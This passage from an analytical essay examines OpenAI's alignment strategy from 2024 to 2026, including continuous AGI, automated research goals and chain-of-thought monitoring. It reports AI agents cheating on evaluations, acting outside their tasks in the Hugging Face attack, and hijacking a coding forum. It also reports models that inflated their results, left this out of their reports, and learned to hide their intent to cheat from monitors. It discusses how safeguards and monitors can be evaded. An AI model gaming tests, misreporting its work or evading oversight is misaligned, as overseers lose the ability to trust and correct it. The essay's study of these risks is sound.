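The company had created another small team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 under the researcher Joshua Achiam. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its six or seven members to other teams. Achiam became chief futurist, the title he held when he testified in Musk's lawsuit three months later, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Mission Alignment helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. Despite its name, it did not work mainly on getting AI systems to follow people's intentions, so its end is weak evidence about how much technical research the company was doing.

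OpenAI also recruited for safety that month, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, and Altman said he would "sleep better tonight". But when TechCrunch asked OpenAI during the trial in May about its current approach to aligning AGI, the company declined to comment.

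## The claim that the transition to AGI is continuous

In March 2025, ten months after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*. In it, OpenAI describes alignment as work that continues from one system to the next, and sets no deadline for solving it. This approach makes sense only if AGI arrives gradually enough for people to learn along the way.

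### The statement of March 2025

OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a discontinuous moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It attributed its early caution over GPT-2 to the older view, and concluded that releasing systems helps safety.

OpenAI thought the difference between the two views explained why people in the field had disagreed about ChatGPT. In its account, those who expected AGI to arrive in a jump saw the release as a setback for safety, and those who expected gradual steps saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz doubted this explanation in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thought ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of spending on AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company, and people can judge those effects good or bad whether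 they expect a jump or gradual steps.

Although OpenAI described the transition as continuous, it expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the result would probably differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s. It named three kinds of failure. People could misuse AI, for example for censorship or scams. A misaligned AI could act against people's values, instructions or intentions. Rapid change could disrupt society by increasing inequality or by helping authoritarian states overtake democracies. Mowshowitz found this list too narrow because, even without misuse or misalignment, people might gradually hand control to AI systems if each handover was useful at the time.

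The company then set out five principles. "Embracing uncertainty" means treating safety as a science and learning from releases as well as from theory. Under "defense in depth", developers stack safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. "Methods that scale" are safety methods that work better as models become more capable. "Human control" includes letting society set the bounds of AI behaviour and keeping people able to intervene in autonomous systems and deactivate them. "Community effort" commits OpenAI to sharing safety research and supporting outside work, because no single organisation can make AGI safe.

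The principle about methods that scale bears most directly on how hard alignment is. One of OpenAI's examples was o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI had used this reasoning to improve the model's alignment. It also hoped to improve alignment by using more computing power, as developers already do to improve intelligence. It believed that people could use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, but said that this was "not yet proven" and that evidence from stronger systems might change its approach. It was cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce aligned systems without special effort.

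These admissions make the post less optimistic than its opening suggests. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* still objected that a company that says it may be building something uncontrollable must prove its plan before relying on it. It also accused OpenAI of treating evidence from new models as the only kind that counts. OpenAI had written that it would learn from releases "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory, but it did not say what theoretical argument would be strong enough to stop a release.

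### Altman's two essays of 2025

Altman had made a similar case that January in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog. He wrote that iterative deployment was still the best way to make an AI system safe. He was also "confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense and said OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence, but he did not express the same confidence about knowing how to align it.

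In June Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*. The singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances too fast for people to predict. Altman wrote that the takeoff had started but that living through it would probably feel manageable. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but "it's one smooth curve".

Altman's description of an exponential curve is correct. If capability doubles every year and stands at 32 today, it was 1 five years ago and will be 1,024 five years from now. Someone who looks at the curve then will see the same shape with larger numbers. Altman finds this comforting, because people who got used to the last few doublings may get used to the next few. But because the curve has the same shape everywhere, no one can tell from its shape which doubling will make AI dangerous.

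In the essay, Altman also defines solving alignment as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed, which predicts its users' short-term preferences very well and exploits them to keep people scrolling.

This goal is more demanding than OpenAI's 2023 goal of making AI systems follow human intent. A feed that shows people what they choose to click on arguably follows their intent from minute to minute, but it fails Altman's test. The word "collectively" also adds the problem of choosing between people's conflicting values, which Leike had left to others. A guarantee is also a higher standard than evidence that convinces experts, so good behaviour in current models could not meet it.

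Altman suggested solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *Reflections*, he had described releasing AI systems as the way to make them safe. The two positions are compatible only if developers learn enough from weaker systems to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complained that Altman's essay tried to convince readers everything would be fine when, in his view, the default outcome was clearly the opposite.

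### Four meanings of "continuous"

People who call AI progress continuous may mean that capability grows smoothly, or that it grows slowly. They may also mean that weaker systems give early warning of how stronger ones will fail, or that people will have time to respond. OpenAI's argument depends on the last two, and smooth growth doesn't guarantee either.

Forecasters usually call progress continuous when new results fit the trend in past data, and a trend can be very steep. The MIRI critic therefore accused OpenAI of "doublespeak" for presenting the transition as manageable while predicting centuries of change within a few years. The critic slightly overstated OpenAI's claim, which was that the transformation would start within a few years. But Altman came closer to the critic's version in June, when he wrote that AI might let people do a decade of research in a year, or even a month.

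An invented example shows how much the speed matters. Suppose capability doubles three times between the first visible failure and a disaster. People have three years to respond if capability doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every month. Growth is smooth in both cases, but if developers need six months to understand and repair the failure, they have plenty of time in the first case and only half the time they need in the second.

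The doublings may also speed up. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the first three take 21 months (12 + 6 + 3), and any number of further doublings would fit into the next three months. Shortages of chips or electricity would stop this long before the 24 months were up, but until then the curve would be continuous.

Developers also see only a few points on the curve, because they learn the effects of a given level of capability when they train a model that reaches it. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a true step from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. For example, a model's chance of breaking out of a test environment might rise from 5 to 95 percent over a single doubling of capability. If each new model is four times as capable as the last, a developer may never build one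 that falls on the slope, and the smooth change will then look like a jump. Training models at smaller intervals would reveal the slope but require more training runs.

OpenAI has since published measurements relevant to this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

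Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that these perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. Models still became much more capable during the flat period, through later stages of training that perplexity does not measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI conceded that it had tested the models on a small amount of text.

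Yudkowsky's comment on the graph points to a bigger problem for early warning. He wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but a safety team can't tell from that range which abilities to prepare for.

### Whether lessons carry over to the next system

The best evidence for OpenAI's position is that several worrying faults first appeared in models too weak to do much damage with them. Examples include the deception and cheating that concerned Leike in models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers noticed these faults and could study them in systems they controlled.

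Before most of these models existed, Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that lessons from one kind of training might not carry over to another. He argued that models trained by imitation might behave well, but that large-scale reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach their successors to lie or seek power, because these strategies work. The later models did lie, which partly confirmed this fear, but they lied clumsily enough for people to catch them, as OpenAI's view would predict.

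Computer security has a longer record of learning from one generation to the next. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who blogs in a personal capacity, gave the iPhone as an example in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (Windows on Theory, 2025). Each generation of the phone has been more secure than the previous ones, and even states now find iPhones difficult to hack.

Barak added that cryptographers had been extremely lucky, because an attacker's work grows exponentially with the defender's. Trying every possible 40-bit key takes 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, attempts. If the attacker's work grew only with the square of the defender's, the defender would have to do about a million units of work instead of 40 for the same protection. Nobody knows which relationship holds between the reliability of alignment and the computing power used for it. If it is the second, improving alignment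 by using more computing power, as OpenAI hopes to do, could require very large amounts of it.

Even engineers who learn from every accident need enough generations of machines, and enough years between them, to make a technology safe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak compared AI with aviation, which took about 50 years to become safe, and thought AI might make a leap like the one from bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

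The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a test of whether early warnings lead to repairs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that the agent behind the attack was trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Developers had known for more than a year that models cheat on tests, but they did not prevent a much more serious version of the same fault.

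Pachocki said the models' training had carried over only in part. The agents respected a boundary against tricking people into helping them, but they took other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. This is a weakness of learning from past failures, because a stronger model can find a harmful action that nobody thought to train against.

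There is also a more hopeful interpretation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, not goals of their own, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The attack may therefore be an early warning about systems that people could not shut down, though how useful the warning is depends on how long developers have before such systems exist.

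### Deception, faster research and use inside the lab

Early warning works only if models are bad at hiding their faults before they become good at it. Suppose a model must make ten correct judgments in a row to hide a bad motive from its testers. If it gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it succeeds in about 3 percent of attempts. At 90 percent accuracy it succeeds in about 35 percent, and at 99 percent accuracy in about 90 percent. Steady improvement in judgment can therefore lead, over a few models, from one that testers almost always catch to one that they usually miss.

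In this example, testers would still catch many clumsy attempts first, which supports OpenAI's claim. But they might catch none if a model could estimate its chances of success and waited until they were good. Testers could also overestimate how well they were doing, because training that penalises every lie they detect does not penalise the lies they miss. Mowshowitz thought it quite likely that safeguards would stop working just as failures became more dangerous, because the same new abilities would cause both.

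Mowshowitz applied similar reasoning to defence in depth. Suppose safety training fails one time in ten, and so does each of four later safeguards, such as testing and monitoring. If the failures are independent, all five happen together once in 100,000 cases. But the skills that get a model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others, so he would count the later four as at most one extra safeguard. If they count as one, all five fail together once in 100 cases. He still favoured stacking safeguards, which work better against misuse and against strange behaviour that isn't malicious.

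Automated research could shorten the time between AI systems even if each were only slightly more capable than the last. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that using AI tools to build better AI was already a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. In September 2026, Kahn reported that OpenAI said its agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. That figure measures the amount of work, but progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

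The best reply is that AI can speed up repairs too, but some parts of a response depend on people. Suppose developers have a year between a warning and a disaster. They need six months of research to find a solution, and auditors and governments then need three months to examine it, so they finish in time. If AI makes all research ten times faster, the time between warning and disaster falls to about five weeks and the research takes less than three, but auditors and governments still need three months. Developers could avoid this by waiting at each step, but they would give up much of the speed they gained from automation.

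OpenAI's case for release also leaves out the time before release, when the Hugging Face attack began and when a company may already be using a model to build the next one. Mowshowitz thought a developer could responsibly move much faster with closed deployment to a limited group than with open deployment to the public, because it would have better options if something went wrong. But closed deployment gives society little chance to adapt, and providing that chance was half of OpenAI's reason for releasing models gradually.

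Mowshowitz still agreed with OpenAI's releases for the time being. He thought the business case for them was very strong and that they happened to make sense for safety too. His condition was that developers use iterative deployment partly "to figure out when to stop".

### How OpenAI's view changed in 2026

Altman began 2026 still committed to gradual release. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), he had called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever", and in his April 2026 principles, quoted by TechRadar, he promised that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course-correct". In July, within days of the news about Hugging Face, he said in a podcast interview that people were now "in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be hugely positive for the world.

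In September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, kept part of the continuous view, writing that AI becomes steadily more intelligent over several years as developers train it on larger computers. But he expected the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the past few, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He also called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems work in situations less and less like their training. In 2025 OpenAI had treated learning from one system to the next as its method, but Pachocki now doubted that the learning would carry over far enough.

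On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. In 2025 it had emphasised learning from the current system to make the next one safe. The new proposal keeps the idea of a series of systems, but a developer that had not learned enough to demonstrate those safeguards would have to wait.

OpenAI also argued for limits by warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This warning is hard to reconcile with the comfort Altman took from the smooth curve in 2025, since gradual progress can still lead to a system that nobody understands.

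Altman went further in a podcast interview released on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that his confidence that OpenAI could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong was "not super-high". He thought limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement mattered more than letting everybody use the models before OpenAI used them for automated research. Altman had not given up on releasing models gradually, but he no longer thought it was enough for systems that help build their successors.

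## Late 2025: catastrophic risk and a schedule for automated AI research

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, more than a year before Altman voiced those doubts, OpenAI set itself the goals of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 November it published *AI progress and recommendations*, in which it called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down.

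### The livestream of October 2025

Altman and Pachocki gave the presentation on the day OpenAI announced its new corporate structure. Pachocki thought deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. He measured progress by how long people would take to do the tasks that models could do, which he put at about five hours for models at the time. He expected this figure to keep rising quickly, partly because models could use much more computing power on each problem. He said people should be willing to let a model use entire data centres for a scientific breakthrough.

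The intern would use a lot of computing power to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". The 2028 system, which Pachocki called a "fully automated AI researcher", would complete larger research projects autonomously. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called these dates the company's first official timeline for AI research, though Leike had given dates for an automated alignment researcher in interviews two years earlier.

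Pachocki warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Altman called them plausible and said that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". The dates are therefore weak evidence of what the company expected, but its commitments to new infrastructure, which Altman put at about $1.4 trillion over many years, suggest that it was at least preparing for rapid progress.

### Five layers of safety

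Pachocki also divided safety into five layers, starting inside the model and working outwards. To see how they differ, suppose OpenAI asks an agent to improve a model's score on a coding test, and the agent comes across a file that contains the answers.

Value alignment concerns what an AI fundamentally cares about and what it does when its instructions are unclear or conflict. It determines whether the agent leaves the file alone even if nobody has forbidden it to look. Goal alignment concerns how the agent follows instructions, such as whether it works on the coding score at all. A reliable agent would report a small improvement as uncertain. Adversarial robustness would keep it on task if a web page contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Systemic safety covers protections that don't depend on the AI's intelligence or alignment, such as a lock on the file.

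Pachocki considered value alignment the most important long-term question for superintelligence. He reasoned that people can't write complete instructions for a system that works for a long time on problems at or beyond the limit of human ability, so they have to rely on its principles. He said value alignment was a hard problem and "definitely not solved yet", but by his reasoning, the longer and more independent projects planned for 2028 would depend on it more heavily.

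Pachocki's main reason for hope was chain-of-thought faithfulness, or keeping a model's written reasoning an accurate record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI tries to preserve this accuracy by leaving part of the reasoning out of training. If training punished a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Pachocki said the method had produced promising results inside OpenAI and in work with outside researchers on whether models scheme. He also thought it could keep working with more powerful models, because training them to be more capable would not directly reward them for hiding their reasoning.

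He admitted that the method was fragile and not guaranteed to work. For example, ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning because OpenAI feared that showing the full text would eventually create pressure to train the model to make it more presentable. Even when the method works, it only helps researchers see what a model is trying to do, and they still have to find a way to change that.

### Catastrophic risk and a possible slowdown

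In the November post, OpenAI wrote that AI systems able to win some of the hardest intellectual competitions seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". This figure was an impression, and it doesn't show how hard the remaining progress would be. A system could be very good at writing code and solving mathematical problems but still be poor at choosing which experiment to run.

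OpenAI based its expectations partly on how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI could complete. In software engineering, this had grown from a few seconds to more than an hour within a few years, and OpenAI expected it to reach days or weeks soon. It did not know "how to think about" systems that could do work that would take a person centuries. It also expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. That forecast proved too cautious, since OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking results in mathematics by autumn 2026.

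The word "catastrophic" was milder than the language of the 2023 Superalignment announcement, which mentioned human extinction. But OpenAI went further in the new post about what the world might have to do, writing that safety and alignment research could help people decide whether the whole field should slow development as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI did not name a finding that would justify a slowdown.

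Altman had made a similar point in the livestream. When asked about working with rival laboratories, he said the whole world might at some point want developers to study the problem together before recursive self-improvement began. The LessWrong post *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* records his answer and its author's doubts about whether he would act on it.

OpenAI was firmer about superintelligence itself. It wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and that this required more technical work. Control is a separate requirement because developers may be able to contain a system whose values they have failed to align. OpenAI suggested that the leading laboratories agree on standards for testing such controls. It applied the requirement to align and control a superintelligence only to deployment,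 not to training one or using one inside the company.

### Two schools of thought

OpenAI based its policy advice on two ways of thinking about AI. The first treats AI as a "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, leaving society time to adapt, so ordinary public policy should be enough. OpenAI applied this view to AI about as capable as what was available in late 2025. It wanted minimal new regulation for most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of such AI, and it opposed different rules in each of the 50 US states. It still wanted governments to protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI and help defend against misuse.

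Other people expect superintelligence to develop and spread faster than anything humanity has experienced. OpenAI argued that if society could not adapt to AI in the normal way, typical regulation probably could not do much either. It therefore proposed working closely with the US executive branch and with agencies in several countries, including their AI safety institutes, to coordinate on problems such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

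The two sets of advice are compatible, because light rules can suit today's systems and become dangerous for later ones. But it is hard to decide when to switch, and OpenAI neither proposed a capability threshold nor said who would judge whether developers had crossed it. If governments wait until AI is changing too fast for ordinary regulation, they may be too late to build the agencies meant to handle it.

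The argument also leaves little room for new legislation, since OpenAI considered most of it unnecessary for normal technology and doubted that it would be enough for superintelligence. A company that disliked regulation might have given the same advice. However, OpenAI also wrote that accountability to public institutions should come first. It compared shared safety standards to building codes, which it said had saved countless lives, but building codes are mandatory. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for more than voluntary agreement, and said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

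OpenAI wanted the world to build resilience whichever school was right. It gave cybersecurity as a model, because software, encryption and emergency teams had reduced the risks of the internet to a level people could live with. That model works well for frequent attacks that do limited damage, but poorly for a failure people could not recover from, because defenders would have no chance to learn from it.

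### A date for the researcher and none for alignment

OpenAI had a date for its automated researcher but none for the alignment work that its own rule required. In 2023, by contrast, it had set a deadline for aligning superintelligence and treated an automated researcher as a means of meeting it.

There are fair reasons for the change. Developers can forecast capabilities from trends such as the length of tasks that AI can complete, but researchers don't agree on a comparable trend for alignment. A condition can also protect people better than a deadline, since superintelligence would have to wait until researchers could align it, however long that took.

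But the condition in the November post doesn't cover the automated researcher, which need not be superintelligent and which OpenAI could use without releasing it to the public. The company could reach its March 2028 goal and run thousands of copies on its own computers without violating the condition, even if value alignment remained unsolved. Those copies could then help build the superintelligence that the condition was about.

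OpenAI has answered that the copies could also work on alignment, which is essentially its 2022 plan. In September 2026 it wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and that it was pursuing automation partly for this reason. It added that these benefits did not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that any decision to proceed must depend on whether people could keep control.

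Kahn reported the objection that alignment may not speed up as much as AI's capabilities. He also called part of Pachocki's case for speed circular, because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The argument isn't strictly circular, since a company may need defences against systems that others build. But it works only if each new model helps defenders more than it adds to the danger, and OpenAI has not shown that it does.

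OpenAI's September data describe research in general, so they do not show whether capabilities or safety research was speeding up more. On LessWrong, a researcher who had joined OpenAI the week before hoped that other companies and AI safety organisations would publish similar figures so that people could compare the two.

### How OpenAI met the intern goal

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were already helping to train other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that Sol had carried out the later stage of Luna's training by itself. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, no model in that family reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's Preparedness Framework.

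On 6 September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that a day earlier the company had acknowledged another case of misalignment, in which its agents had hijacked a German coding forum.

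The definition sets no success rate and allows people to help. OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers also gave agents very little high-level planning. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with figures for work that agents finished without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), these success rates rose quickly between March and October:

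| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The October figures also show why the words "under human direction" matter in the definition of an intern. Suppose a three-day task consists of four six-hour parts, and an agent has a 35 percent chance of completing each one unaided. If the parts are independent, it completes all four in about 1.5 percent of attempts (0.35⁴ ≈ 0.015). An agent that corrects its own mistakes would do better, but a person who steps in between the parts could still make a large difference.

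OpenAI's best-known figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation in mid-August. Before June the ratio had been below one. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. Usage was very uneven, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices and the top tenth using more than $7,000. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

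The success rates in the September report come closer to measuring useful work, but they can mislead because they leave out cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded. If agents clearly succeeded at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly failed at 20, and the other 40 were hard to judge, the reported success rate would be 67 percent. If agents had actually succeeded at only 10 of those 40, the true rate would be 50 percent. This could matter most for alignment research, whose results are often hard to judge.

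The follow-up shows that agents still struggled with some important work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Researchers complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI examined, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

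In September OpenAI also admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", or full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help. This went further than the November 2025 post, which had said that controlling a finished superintelligence needed more technical work, because the new admission covered the process that might produce one. OpenAI was still aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In 2025 Pachocki had described that researcher as fully automated, but OpenAI now described it as working under human supervision.

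### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested models on work closer to the 2028 goal than to the intern goal. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the models had to invent a training technique, try it out and improve it without human help. The researchers compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

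Neither technique came close to matching SDPO's improvement over an existing method. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of that improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the technique, the figure was 15 percent. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

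Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean, even when the technique does nothing. Both models wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only briefly in its report, and Sol did not mention them.

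Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but could not fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

The test was demanding because it compared the models with a single human success. Most human researchers with the same computing power would probably not invent something as good as SDPO either. The test also covered only one task, but Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result in August when it gave several leading models an open-ended research problem and none found a fundamentally new method.

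All of this is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have built an intern, since interns work on problems that other people have defined. The exaggerated reports are a bigger problem for its plan to automate alignment research. People would have to check every result for tricks the agents had not mentioned, and an alignment technique that only seemed to work could be much more dangerous than a disappointing training method.

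AI may also speed up research considerably before it can invent new methods. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would be several months before OpenAI's date for an automated researcher.

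METR then tested models on work that depends more on judgment and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers need both skills, although Anthropic's agents had beaten people at correcting faults for which tests already existed. If AI learns to improve training methods before it learns to design good safety tests, automated research will speed up capabilities first.

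## September 2026: why OpenAI's chief scientist calls alignment unsolved

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki argues that researchers cannot predict how a more capable AI system will behave in new situations, so they have to observe it, and that their main way of doing this is getting weaker. His claim that no lab has solved alignment is therefore partly about what people know. Even if a system were well aligned, a careful developer could have reason to hesitate because no one could show that it was.

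### Grown more than designed

Pachocki dates his concern to mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of models that reason in writing. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people.

He starts from the claim that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times, and nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the model, much as neuroscientists can study parts of a brain, but they can't fully explain what the whole does. OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the company. Current methods also improve easily measured abilities faster than others, which puts good values at a disadvantage because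 they are hard to measure.

An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before building it, but most knowledge of a grown system comes from tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Pachocki therefore calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. For example, if a model has learned in thousands of office tasks not to read private email, that training doesn't determine what it will do when it runs a company's network and finds another AI agent's stored notes. Pachocki adds that models' working conditions are changing quickly as AI systems start to interact. He also wants a model to keep its values whether or not it believes people are supervising it, which is hard to test because a test is a form of supervision.

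Researchers had worried about generalization for years. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argued that AGI trained like the best models of the time could learn goals that conflict with human interests and generalize beyond its training. Ngo worked at OpenAI when the paper came out. Pachocki worries instead that good values will fail to generalize, but in either case the model could behave perfectly in training.

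Pachocki writes that no satisfactory theory of generalization exists and that people probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Such a theory would let researchers predict from a model's training what it would do in a situation nobody had tested. For now, he considers the ability to check alignment techniques arguably even more important than the techniques themselves.

### Goal alignment and value alignment

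Pachocki builds on his distinction from the 2025 livestream between goal alignment (following instructions) and value alignment (what an AI cares about). In the essay, goal alignment includes knowing whose instructions take priority and trying to understand what people want. Value alignment requires an AI to generalize from its principles, even in unfamiliar or hostile situations. He writes that an aligned AI should act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity".

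If a hospital asks an agent to cut its electricity bill, an agent with good goal alignment will look for savings and report them accurately. One with good value alignment will also leave the ventilation running at night, even if nobody thought to forbid switching it off. Pachocki admits that the boundary between the two kinds of alignment is blurry, because an agent that truly cared about the hospital's goal would try to understand the intentions behind it.

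### Two ways of training for good behaviour

Pachocki says developers currently use two main classes of method. One rewards good behaviour, usually as judged by another AI, while the model is learning to achieve goals. Today's assistants depend on this method, and it can work very well in the average case, but it is brittle because it relies on the range of situations that training covers and on how well the model generalizes from them.

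Even a model that usually behaves well is more likely to make a bad choice as tasks get longer. If a model chooses well in 999 of every 1,000 decisions, and its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one bad choice in about 63 percent of tasks that take 1,000 decisions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Many such mistakes would be harmless, but a single one could cause serious harm if the agent has access to important systems.

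The other class of method draws on what the model learned from its original training text. That text describes many honest and considerate people, so developers can add more such examples or steer the model towards the ones it has already seen. These methods can fail if developers then train the model on very hard objectives, because it can learn motivated reasoning, twisting well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. For example, an agent might reason that a system's owner would surely want the work finished, and so would not mind if it borrowed a password. Pachocki thinks something like this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

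OpenAI invests heavily in both approaches and in combinations of them, but they don't obviously make up for each other's weaknesses. Values learned from text might guide a model in situations that its rewards never covered, but the training that makes the model more capable can also erode them. Pachocki reports meaningful progress, but warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

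### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI's main check is still chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning. This works only if training gives the model no incentive to hide its plans. Pachocki accepts that it can't reveal tendencies a model acts on without reasoning about them. But it lets researchers watch the part of a model's ability that comes from reasoning.

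An earlier OpenAI study, which Pachocki co-wrote, supports the company's rule against supervising a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model mostly stopped stating plans to cheat, but it still cheated often and had learned to hide its intent.

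Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less than before:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, exchanges with other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to keep the reasoning separate.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
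- Better initial training makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

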